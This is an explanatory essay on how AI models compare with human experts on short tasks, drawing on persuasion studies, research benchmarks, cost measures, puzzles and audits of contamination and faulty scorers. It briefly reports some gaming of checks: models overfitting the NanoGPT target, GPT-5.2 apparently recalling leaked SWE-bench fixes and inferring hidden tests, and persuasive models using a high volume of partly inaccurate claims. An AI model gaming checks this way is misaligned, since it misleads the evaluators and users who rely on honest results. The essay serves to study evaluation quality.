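In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people online to rate their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100. Participants then chatted by text with a person or an AI model that tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. The chats lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group instead chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics, and the researchers measured persuasion as how much further opinion moved in the other groups than in the control group.

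The human persuaders were skilled and well motivated. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals by vote, got about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for a £1,000 first prize. They also earned a bonus for each conversation that increased with their success relative to the AI. Another 87 persuaders had qualified through a tournament with 1,154 entrants. The median professional canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations.

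| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers also estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 people in the first two studies, and even the highest was not above the AI's average.

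Forty-three of the debaters then came back for eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made about 50% more factual claims per conversation, but their effect rose by only one point, which could be due to chance. The AI still led them by 4.1 points.

Slowing the AI down made much more difference. Its unrestricted replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. So the AI wins when both sides get the same quarter of an hour of chat, but only ties when it must also write at a human pace.

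The tie suggests that the AI's arguments were no better, word for word, than the debaters'. The AI just made more of them when it ran at full speed, with about 37 checkable claims per conversation compared with about 12 under the limits. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Some of the models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. A win at persuasion is therefore weak evidence that a model argues more soundly than an expert.

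Hackenburg and colleagues also compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers at persuading people to donate money. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Relative to the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the model by 21.3 pence.

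Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the canvassers nor the model had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later.

The experiments cover text chats between strangers, with paid participants who had signed up. Canvassers might do better face to face. But there is strong evidence that models do at least as well as experts at this one kind of short task, including when the model has to type like a person.

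### Research problems with equal budgets

RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning problems, gave an early comparison in 2024. According to METR (2026), agents did better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. PaperBench, another benchmark of AI research, showed the same pattern in 2025.

An agent that beats experts after two hours on an eight-hour problem won't necessarily beat them on a two-hour task. Two hours into the longer problem, an expert may have spent much of the time reading the code and planning changes that will help later, while the agent has already submitted a few quick improvements. The agent's fast start is less of an advantage on a task the expert can finish in twenty minutes, because the expert will also have a result by then.

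Later models do far better on these problems. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, a web page built from METR's records, gives a pass rate of 9% for the later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 38% for GPT-5, 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6. The pass mark is the experts' average score after about eight hours, so a model that almost always reaches it probably does better than most of them.

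That is a good result for the models, but it doesn't come from an equal-time comparison. METR gives agents enough tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) for their success rate to level off. The result also covers only seven problems, all public, although Anthropic says it did not train Opus 4.6 on them.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) makes a closer comparison on eight new problems that remain secret. They include choosing data to train a language model and adjusting a trained model to match human preferences. The person or model being tested only designs the experiments and interprets the results. Claude Opus 4.8 writes and runs the code for everyone, so programming skill hardly matters. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on one H100, a chip used to train AI models, or after 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first.

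Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts got 4 to 16 hours of paid reading time before they started, and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the models were compared with the best attempt. This makes the test harder for the models, because each model's results were averaged over six attempts per problem instead of picking the best.

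They then compared how much computing each side needed to reach the same score. If the expert took the full 40 hours to reach their final score and a model reached it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it did better than the best experts. Claude Fable 5.1 had 1.68 on the seven problems it would work on, but its interval was 0.76 to 3.81, so it may have done worse than them. Opus 4.8 had 0.84, and o1, from 2024, had 0.07.

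A multiplier of 2.3 means that the model reached a given score sooner, not that its final results were 2.3 times as good. The multipliers of leading models have doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months since 2023. Which trend matters more to a company depends on whether it wants results quickly or wants the best possible result.

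The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied by chance, and ignored later improvements smaller than that. But even Fable 5.1, one of the best models, rarely repeated an experiment to check its results. Neither the experts' solutions nor the 540 model solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a new component. Most of the experts combined known methods.

The problems also came with a fast, reliable score, which real research often lacks. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four problems and retested two models. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to about 0.06. With so few problems, both falls could be due to chance. The experts had worked with the score, so the lower multipliers compare models without it to people who had it. They still suggest that models that beat experts on well-scored problems may not do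 so on vaguer ones.

Models can also finish faster than experts but succeed less often. On *EpiBench* (2026), a benchmark of research tasks for agents that handle both text and images, experts with PhDs took about 39 hours to work through all the tasks. The models took between 7 and 26 hours, but their success rates were far lower. Giving the models as much time as the experts would help only if they could use the extra hours productively.

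### What the same money buys

In July 2026, METR introduced the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. Suppose a person makes a program 1% faster for every $2,500, while an agent gets the first 1% for $500 but needs $5,000 in total to reach 2%. The agent's expenditure horizon is $5,000, because the person also reaches 2% at that budget. The agent improves the program more than the person does on smaller budgets, and less on larger ones.

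Unlike a time horizon, this measure uses the size of the improvement instead of a pass or fail, and it includes what both the models and the experts spend, including the cost of running experiments.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Contributors had cut the training time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes by April 2026, through 82 records. An earlier post by METR (2026) found that four of the records were credited to an AI agent alongside a person. One of those agents had found that the program was silently ignoring one of its settings, which people had missed for months.

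To estimate the cost of the human work, METR interviewed two of the most productive contributors about six of their records. Those six had taken about 140 hours and made training 9.8% faster in total. METR also had a model estimate the hours behind every record, then raised the model's estimates because they were too low for those six. This gave about 16 hours of work per 1% speed-up, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500.

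METR then had six models try to improve on the record from March 2026, each with a budget of up to $10,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but METR found no gains when it measured again, so their expenditure horizons were $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest speed-up, about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 achieved about 1%.

At $150 an hour, $3,300 pays for 22 hours of human work. By this estimate, Opus 4.8 can match a skilled contributor who has nearly three working days. But the answer depends heavily on what the human work costs:

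| Assumed human cost of a 1% speed-up | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the estimated cost of the human work changes Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold. The true cost could well be above $2,500, because METR left out about 500 more hours that one contributor spent over the year thinking and talking about ideas. Counting them would lengthen the agents' horizons. However, the person who maintains the contest would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. The rest came from tricks that fitted this one target too closely, such as stopping training as soon as the model reached the required standard.

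Experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks a better setup would waste less. It doubts that this would lengthen the horizons much, because the agents had mostly run out of ideas. GPT-5.5, for example, tried about 650 variants of its solution, most of them small changes to the same few settings. For the same reason, a company can't get ten times the improvement by running a good $1,000 agent ten times. If an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, a second run mostly finds what the first one found.

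The models METR used were soon out of date, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* pointed out, and newer ones may keep improving for longer. *OWE-Bench* (2026) tested models on 26 long engineering tasks, with time limits ranging from 1/128 of the full limit to the full limit. GPT-6 Astra scored 8.1% with the shortest limit and 44.2% with the full one. Each doubling of the limit added between 3 and 6.5 points, and the last added 5.6, slightly more than the average. People will still overtake the model eventually if their scores rise faster than that, but otherwise they may never do so.

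An agent that is better value than experts at every budget has no expenditure horizon. In a note on alternative measures, METR (2026) suggests using the ratio of what agents and experts cost to reach the same score, which can still be calculated in this case. Jaffe and Sherburn's results come close to it. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including computing and the model that wrote the code, while an expert's attempt cost $9,123.

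### Answering without working it out

All these models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and most can run programs and correct their mistakes. A much stricter test, which makes them answer immediately, shows how much of their success on short tasks depends on this extra work.

In December 2025 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used METR's method on easy maths problems, except that the models were not allowed to reason in writing. The human times were estimated by Opus 4.5 rather than measured. Redwood asked it how long each problem would take a typical entrant in the AIME, an American contest for school students who are good at maths. The researcher thought these estimates looked reasonable, but an error in them would shift every horizon.

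*Think Fast*, a paper from June 2026, applied the approach to a wider set of tasks, including puzzles and questions about cause and effect. It used data from models released between 2019 and April 2026 to predict that horizons without written reasoning could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

In 2026, GPT-6 Astra seems to have passed the time horizon predicted for 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, which reused the same tests, puts its horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, although Astra gets too many of the questions right for a precise figure. Even the bottom of the plausible range, 8 minutes, is above the prediction. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes from maths questions alone. Astra did especially well on questions that need several steps in a row, such as following a chain of look-ups, which a model without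 written reasoning has to do entirely internally.

Astra's half-hour horizon without written reasoning is remarkable, but METR's November update puts its ordinary horizon at about a working week. That is roughly 80 times as long, though the comparison is rough because the two figures come from different tasks. Going without reasoning lowers success less on short tasks, but the loss is still important. If Astra's success without reasoning falls with task length as gradually as Opus 4.5's does with reasoning, a 30-minute horizon means that it passes about 93% of one-minute tasks and 83% of four-minute tasks. With reasoning and tools, leading models pass roughly 95 to 98% of METR's four-minute tasks.

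A model may know enough to answer most one-minute questions immediately, but on tasks that take a few minutes, its reliability depends on whether it can work through the problem. Giving an expert four minutes while making the model answer immediately is quite a different test from letting both take notes and check their work.

### What should count as the same time?

An hour of a person's work is fairly easy to define, but how much work a model does in an hour depends on its chips and on how it spends the time. In the *OWE-Bench* tests with shorter time limits, the GPT models spent 93 to 99% of a typical run generating text. The Claude models spent 32 to 73% of a typical run generating text, and much of the rest waiting for programs to run. Chips that generate text twice as fast would let the GPT models do almost twice as much before the limit, without making them more capable.

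Equal budgets can also leave thinking time unequal. Jaffe and Sherburn gave people and models the same amount of computing for experiments, but didn't limit how much a model could write while an experiment ran. When they made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments, its multiplier rose by a factor of about 1.4, although the uncertainty interval included no gain. An expert can also think while an experiment runs, but far more slowly.

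Models can also make many attempts at once. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a 32-hour budget on five RE-Bench problems that consisted of 16 separate two-hour attempts, with the best one counting. Run in parallel, those attempts would take two hours. This approach makes sense when the agent can see its score, since someone can keep the best result. On one problem the agent could not see its score, so Google DeepMind used the average instead. Most short office jobs are more like that problem, and sixteen drafts of an email are little help if someone has to read them all to find the good one.

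The best of 16 attempts by a model can fairly be compared with the best of 16 people's attempts, but not with one person's only attempt. METR points out that people and agents should also know their limit in advance, because someone with a week to do a job approaches it differently from someone with a day.

Published test results often include little information about the resources a model used. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that the leaderboards for two well-known programming benchmarks state no limit on tokens. Its estimates of the usual budget for one of them, SWE-Bench Pro, ranged from 473,000 to 16 million tokens per attempt. Two models with the same score may therefore have used very different numbers of tokens, and neither score measures what an expert could do with the same resources.

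METR prefers money to time as a measure because money puts computing, experiments and salaries on one scale. But prices change for reasons unrelated to ability. In early trials, a small change in how Jaffe and Sherburn's software reused earlier text cut their model costs by about four-fifths. This made the agent look much better when measured by money, although its results were unchanged.

Ord has suggested that agents' costs may be growing faster than their time horizons. If so, some of the measured progress would come from higher spending, and the best agents would be getting less competitive with people on cost. Redwood Research disagrees, estimating that leading models do tasks at their 50% horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share has not risen as models have improved.

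Even the 3% figure excludes the cost of finding the failures. Suppose a job takes an expert an hour and costs $100. An agent attempts it for $3 and succeeds half the time. If failures are obvious, the expert does only the jobs the agent failed, and the average cost per job falls to $53. If the expert needs 15 minutes to check each attempt, the average rises to $78. If checking takes half an hour, it rises to $103, which is more than having the expert do every job.

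## On which short tasks do models still do worse than people?

Debating policy and tuning language models are a small part of the short work people do, so the claim that models match people across most kinds of short task needs much wider evidence. In 2026, models were still worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments and at learning small games without instructions, though they were catching up quickly on the games. They also made many mistakes with everyday emails, calendars and bills. In 2025, using a computer screen was one of their clearest weaknesses.

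### Software, mathematics and computer screens

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from the published results of nine existing benchmarks. METR chose benchmarks that had scores for many leading models and at least some information about how long the tasks take people. The quality of that information varied a lot:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Source of the human times |
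|---|---|---|
| METR's own suite | Software and research | Mostly timed baseliners |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | Thomas Kwa of METR timed himself on some of the questions |
| Mock AIME | Practice papers for a harder contest | Kwa's estimate of how to divide three hours among 15 questions |
| OSWorld | Using desktop programs by looking at the screen | Lengths of demonstrations |
| WebArena | Carrying out requests on websites | Publicly available records of the tasks |

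METR also increased the length it assigned to tasks that people often failed, which it had not done in its original paper. People succeed on about 72% of OSWorld tasks, so METR divided every human time on that benchmark by 0.72. This raises the median human time, which Epoch AI puts at about 112 seconds, to roughly two and a half minutes.

The same correction has a stranger effect on the mathematics contest, where it makes one question longer than the whole exam. Kwa assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, which gives it about 24 of the exam's 180 minutes. His reference contestant, who gets about 10 of the 15 questions right, has a 10% chance of solving the last one. Dividing 24 minutes by 0.1 turns it into a four-hour task. A horizon on this benchmark therefore partly reflects how few people can solve a problem, and a model can get a long horizon by solving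 questions that nobody works on for more than half an hour.

In early 2025, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more on science questions, mathematics and programming, and these were doubling every two to six months. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on the screen tasks in OSWorld and WebArena. If the software horizon was about 100 minutes, the horizon on screen tasks was one to two and a half minutes.

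The reliability of that gap depends on an assumption about how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Many benchmarks publish only one overall percentage per model, which doesn't show this slope. For those benchmarks, METR assumed the average slope from its own suite, where each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

The shortcut probably causes little error for OSWorld. The best systems in 2025 scored a little over 40%, according to Epoch AI. If every task took two and a half minutes, a model scoring 40% would have a horizon of about 97 seconds using METR's slope. A slope half as steep would give about one minute, and a slope twice as steep would give about two. All three estimates are far below the software horizon. The shortcut is riskier when a model's score is far from 50%. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark with enough detail to measure the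 slope directly, it greatly overestimated the horizon of OpenAI's o4-mini.

Inaccurate mouse clicks explain some of the weakness. They accounted for 75% of the failures examined in the OSWorld paper. But agents also did badly on WebArena, where they could read the underlying structure of a web page instead of looking at a picture of it.

### Have models caught up on the screen?

METR found that horizons on screen tasks were growing about as fast as those on software tasks but were roughly two years behind. If that lag has lasted, the best models of late 2026 should have a horizon of about 40 minutes on screen tasks, as o1 had on software tasks in December 2024. Dividing GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week by 40 to 100 gives a similar estimate of 24 minutes to an hour.

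A model with a 40-minute horizon and METR's assumed slope would pass about 91% of two-and-a-half-minute screen tasks, compared with about 72% for people. It would pass only 56% of half-hour ones. These figures are projections from a 2025 trend, so they don't establish that models now beat people at using a computer. But given these projections, the 2025 gap is no longer a good reason to think models lose on two-minute screen tasks. Any remaining weakness is more likely to appear on tasks of 15 to 30 minutes.

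Models may not catch up this way in other domains. METR found that the time between failures of Tesla's self-driving system doubled only about every 20 months. Growth was at least exponential in every domain METR examined, but OSWorld was one of very few with a short horizon, so METR could not say whether domains with short horizons usually catch up or stagnate.

The benchmarks also leave out most kinds of work. METR gives the example of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, whose main skills the benchmarks almost entirely omit. Deciding whether a patient looks worse than an hour ago is a very short task for a nurse, but these results don't show how well a model would do it.

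### Puzzles that people find easy

In 2025, AI critics' favourite example of a short task that models failed was finding the letter r in "strawberry". In their essay *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis used a failed attempt to label the r's as evidence against sweeping forecasts. Language models read tokens, which are often whole words or large parts of words, so the individual letters are not directly part of the input. A person can see the letters on the page, so the task takes a second or two.

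Marcus and Davis also mention counting words. Early GPT models failed to count the words in passages of a dozen words, and later ones still had trouble with longer texts. But as they point out, ordinary computer programs have counted words almost perfectly for decades. An agent that can run such programs doesn't need to count words, or letters in typed text, itself. These failures therefore matter mainly when a model has to answer without tools. Marking letters in a picture also requires vision, so a counting program is not enough.

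The ARC-AGI tests, run by the ARC Prize Foundation, provide a much better record of models overcoming a weakness. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The best model score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3% in May 2025 to above 90% in July 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the older ARC-AGI-1, according to the foundation's page on the model (July 2026).

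ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small interactive environments, similar to simple video games. The player gets no instructions, so they have to discover the goal and what each action does. In *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), the foundation reported that people can solve every environment, while the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. In September GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% with the foundation's standard scaffold, which is the score comparable with the earlier ones. It scored far higher with a second scaffold.

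The human figure of 100% and Astra's 62.7% don't measure quite the same thing. The 100% means that people can solve every environment, which can be true even if no single person solves them all. A model's score also depends on how many actions it takes compared with people, so a model could finish an environment and still lose points for taking too many. Even so, a system that needs far more moves than a person to work out a simple game is worse at learning it.

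Such puzzles were designed to be easy for people and hard for AI, so even a whole set of them is weak evidence about how many short tasks models do worse than people. One such puzzle is enough to refute a claim that models match people on *every* short task, but not the claim about most short tasks. METR listed ARC-AGI among the tests it might add to its study of domains, but warned that some visual puzzles of this kind may not represent economically valuable work.

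A collection of famous failures overstates how often AI fails, but benchmarks can be biased in AI's favor. METR says in its January note that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do within a year or two. Work on which nobody expects progress soon is less likely to become a benchmark, so METR's study of domains could overstate how quickly AI improves across all work.

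### Emails, calendars and bills

ShellBench, a newer benchmark, is based on ordinary requests instead of puzzles. It draws on more than ten million anonymised interactions with AI agents, and tests agents on multi-step personal errands in a simulated environment with emails, calendars, receipts, chats, out-of-date information and fraudulent messages. The leading agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta failed more than a third of their attempts, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*.

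Some of the failures would embarrass a human assistant. In one task, agents overlooked the need to collect a child from school 79.5% of the time. In another, they recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3% of cases. When handling a laptop handover record, they failed to spot and hide a confidential bank token in 18.6% of attempts. About a tenth of otherwise correct attempts broke a safety requirement.

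Of the results here, these come closest to sampling what people want done, but they don't include human scores or times. A parent would be unlikely to forget a school pick-up four times out of five, but the parent would know about it before opening the inbox, while the agent had to find it among everything else. A fairer comparison would be a temporary assistant on their first morning, just as METR's baseliners are new to the code they work on. That assistant would probably miss some things too, but the agents' results don't show how many.

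Even without human scores, the three identical runs of each task show how consistent the models are. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, yet it succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks. An office that has seen an agent succeed once at such a task therefore has reason to be cautious about leaving the agent to do it alone. On METR's suite, models' repeated attempts at a task had the same outcome much more often than independent attempts would, but a messy inbox may give an agent more chances to act differently each time.

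The scaffold, meaning the software around a model, also made a large difference. UA.News reports that Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in the Pi scaffold and 38.1% in Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in Pi but lost to it in Claude Code. If the human score on these errands turned out to be 50%, Muse Wonder Full would be above human level only in Pi. ShellBench did not test the models in the companies' own consumer products, where they might do better still.

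### Tasks that need judgment

In the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, METR tested models on two judgment tasks connected with AI research. The models scored philosophical arguments and designed new AI evaluations, which METR researchers then rated.

Scoring an argument is the shorter of the two tasks. Models fell short of human performance at it, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article. The summary doesn't give the size of the gap, so it's unclear whether the models were close to human level, agreeing with experts only slightly less often than experts agree with one another, or often preferred the weaker argument.

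A philosophical argument also has no answer key. Thoughtful people disagree about which arguments are good, so someone has to decide whose scores count as correct. If the reference scores come from one group of experts, a person who shares their training has an advantage over a model with different but equally defensible standards. That makes the result weaker evidence that models are generally unable to judge arguments, but it still matters, because a useful research assistant must be able to apply the standards of the people it works for.

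The result is still striking because models outdid champion debaters at changing people's minds. A system can evidently be very good at producing persuasive arguments without being as good as people at grading them. The two abilities usually go together in people, so someone who had only read about the debates might easily have assumed that models could also grade arguments as well as people do.

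Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that METR now rates Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Both statements can be true if the bar is a minimum standard of competent work and "useful" means that a METR researcher would want the evaluation. Most people's first attempts at designing a research study would also meet that minimum standard without being useful in this sense.

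Either way, models are improving at this, and the year's progress from "clearly below" to "borderline above" suggests that judgment is not beyond them. But verbal ratings can't be converted into a doubling time, and a rater's idea of what is useful can change as the models improve. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

### Can one time scale rank all these tasks?

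A model can finish software work that takes people days and still fail to learn a game that people pick up quickly. Marcus and Davis argue that this makes the time scale meaningless. Their simplest example is counting the words in a passage. The time this takes a person depends almost entirely on the passage's length, so a tester can make the task as long as they like without making it more complicated.

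They suggest that someone could put together two reasonable sets of counting and question-answering tasks, one taking people 30 seconds on average and the other 20 minutes, with GPT-4 scoring 50% on both. GPT-4's horizon of about four minutes would then just reflect which tasks METR happened to choose. Similarly, they note that Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon, while Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for half a decade, and averaging those times wouldn't measure how hard it is to write a song.

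METR accepts much of the premise. On its page of measurements, it describes AI abilities as uneven relative to people's and expects horizons on economically valuable tasks to vary over several orders of magnitude. It defines each horizon for a particular set of tasks, just as an inflation rate is defined for a particular basket of goods. Baskets with different shares of rent and bread give different price levels, but economists can use either one to see how quickly prices rise. On this view, Marcus and Davis's two sets of tasks would give GPT-4 two different horizons.

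This reply works only if human time predicts success within the chosen set, which researchers can check. Kwa and colleagues checked METR's original suite and found a strong overall relation between human time and model success. In its study of domains, METR excluded a benchmark from the main analysis if doubling the human time multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28 for more than half of the models.

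Two video benchmarks fail this check. On one, Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline to 50% would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video, which METR did not consider meaningful. On the other benchmark, models usually scored lower on clips of 8 to 15 seconds than on clips of 15 to 60 seconds.

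METR suspects that a longer video doesn't add many steps to the work. A typical question is about a few moments, however long the video is. People can also skip around, so a question about an hour of video doesn't take an hour to answer. Marcus later argued that Mythos Preview's 16-hour horizon doesn't show that the model can, for example, discuss the plot of a new two-hour film. He is right, but the film's length isn't what makes that task hard.

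The check can also stop working as models improve. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the time people needed seemed to predict GPT-4 Turbo's results quite well but those of the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro only weakly, though METR cautions that there were few questions. Once a model can answer most of the questions in a set, its remaining failures may have more to do with odd gaps in its knowledge, or with faulty questions, than with how long people need.

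The kind of task can also matter far more than its length. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents succeeded on an estimated 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours and 35% of those that take four to eight, a drop of 11 percentage points. But they succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training and only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models.

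If METR's formula holds for these tasks, length alone could explain the difference between monitoring and coding only if the coding tasks took people about 40 times as long as the monitoring tasks. Coding tasks may well be longer on average, but a 40-fold difference seems unlikely. All of these tasks come from AI research, which covers a much narrower range than the short work of a hospital or a law firm.

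Marcus and Davis are therefore right that no single time scale can rank tasks across different kinds of work. Their objection is strongest for short tasks, where how long a task takes people is a poor guide to its difficulty even within METR's software suite. They go too far in concluding that it makes no sense to use the chart to predict anything, since METR can still measure how fast models improve on the tasks it chose. But a horizon of a working week in software is no evidence that a model can do a nurse's two-minute task, and a model that fails at a two-minute game may still be able to do a week's programming.

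## How can real ability be told from a flaw in the test?

A model may pass a task without having the ability it tests, because it remembers the answer or exploits a weakness in the scorer. It may also fail a task it can do, because the scorer rejects good work or the scaffold deletes information the model needs. The results so far reflect ability only if neither happens. Such errors matter a great deal for claims about short tasks. Leading models pass well over 90% of METR's four-minute tasks, so faults in a few percent of tasks can determine whether the models look better or worse than people.

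### Contamination

Contamination almost always raises scores, and old, popular benchmarks are the most exposed to it. Partly remembering one name from a solution can be enough for a model to pass.

The SWE-bench Verified benchmark contains 500 real bugs from the history of well-known open-source programs. The model gets the code from before the bug was fixed and a description of the bug, and hidden tests check the model's fix. Anyone can find the code and the original fixes online.

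OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) tested what a chat version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash remembered of the benchmark. GPT-5 questioned each model about every problem over 15 rounds, adapting its questions to the answers. Another model judged how much the answers revealed, and a further check made sure that GPT-5 had not given the details away itself. All three models reproduced the original repair or exact details of the problem description for some problems. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only the problem's reference number.

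Recalling a repair under questioning doesn't prove that a model relied on memory during the test. Problems that nobody should be able to solve from the description provide better evidence of this. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one, the hidden tests required a new option with a particular name, but the description did not ask for it. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that a later version of the software might have such an option and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

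Those 31 problems make up 6% of the benchmark. Some of the solutions may have been lucky guesses, but an error of this size is as large as the rise in the best published score over the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, cites earlier work that similarly found that a substantial share of reported SWE-bench solutions came from leaked answers or weak tests.

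The simplest protection is to keep the tasks private. METR does this for most of its suite, and it runs open models only through providers that don't retain the data. But privacy depends on everyone who handles the tasks. Only 12 of the 338 problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, are public. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, OpenAI funded the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to a subset of the problems. Outsiders can't tell from the scores whether OpenAI trained on that subset, and access alone doesn't show that it did.

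Comparing a model's results on public and private tasks can suggest contamination but rarely shows whether it occurred. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon dropped when METR's public tasks were excluded, and most of the drop came from a few RE-Bench problems. Those problems are public, but they are also a different kind of task from METR's private ones. Opus 4.6 may have done well on them because it is good at machine-learning research.

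Testers can also write tasks after a model's training data was collected. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives an informal example, in which the model GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2. The game came out after the model's knowledge cut-off, so the model can't have memorised it, though its training data may well have included a great deal about the first Slay the Spire. Testers also have to time people on new tasks, which may be easier or harder than the old ones, so new results are difficult to compare with earlier ones.

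Testers can also change a known problem so that the same method gives a different answer. They can change the numbers in a mathematics problem, or rename the functions and alter the required output in a programming problem. A model that recalls the old answer will then fail.

Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 original problems and 70 of the altered ones. If people find both versions equally hard, much of the difference is probably due to memory. If the model had solved 85 of the altered problems, chance could easily explain the gap. This comparison doesn't detect a model that has memorised the method, and rewording can accidentally make a problem less clear. A human control group helps with unclear wording, because people will struggle with it too.

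### Faulty scorers

A scorer can be too strict and reject good work, or too lenient and accept bad work. Overly strict scoring was a serious problem in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI examined the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six experienced software engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%).

In 49 of the 82, the tests required details of the repair that the description did not specify. One test tried to load a function by a name that appeared nowhere in the description, so any repair that used a different name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for features beyond those described. One description covered a single fault in a mathematics program, but the tests came from a repair that had fixed three. The remaining seven had other problems.

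OpenAI examined only problems that o3 often failed, and these 82 make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark. If the other 418 are sound, a model that solved all of them and none of the faulty ones would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. Anyone who concluded from that score that AI still couldn't make almost a fifth of these repairs would have seriously underestimated AI's ability.

The audit could not reveal how many tests were too lenient. If a test accepts bad repairs, o3 probably passed it, so OpenAI had no reason to examine that problem. Three experts had also checked every problem when OpenAI assembled the benchmark in 2024. Their review removed most of the original 1,699 problems but, worryingly, missed at least 82 faulty ones.

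OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then examined those tasks, ran the tests and read the models' attempts, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. In a second review, five software engineers checked each suspicious task and judged 249 to be broken.

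This audit did look for lenient tests. The engineers considered them the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-led review. The two reviews agreed fairly well on whether a task was broken, but less well on what was wrong with it.

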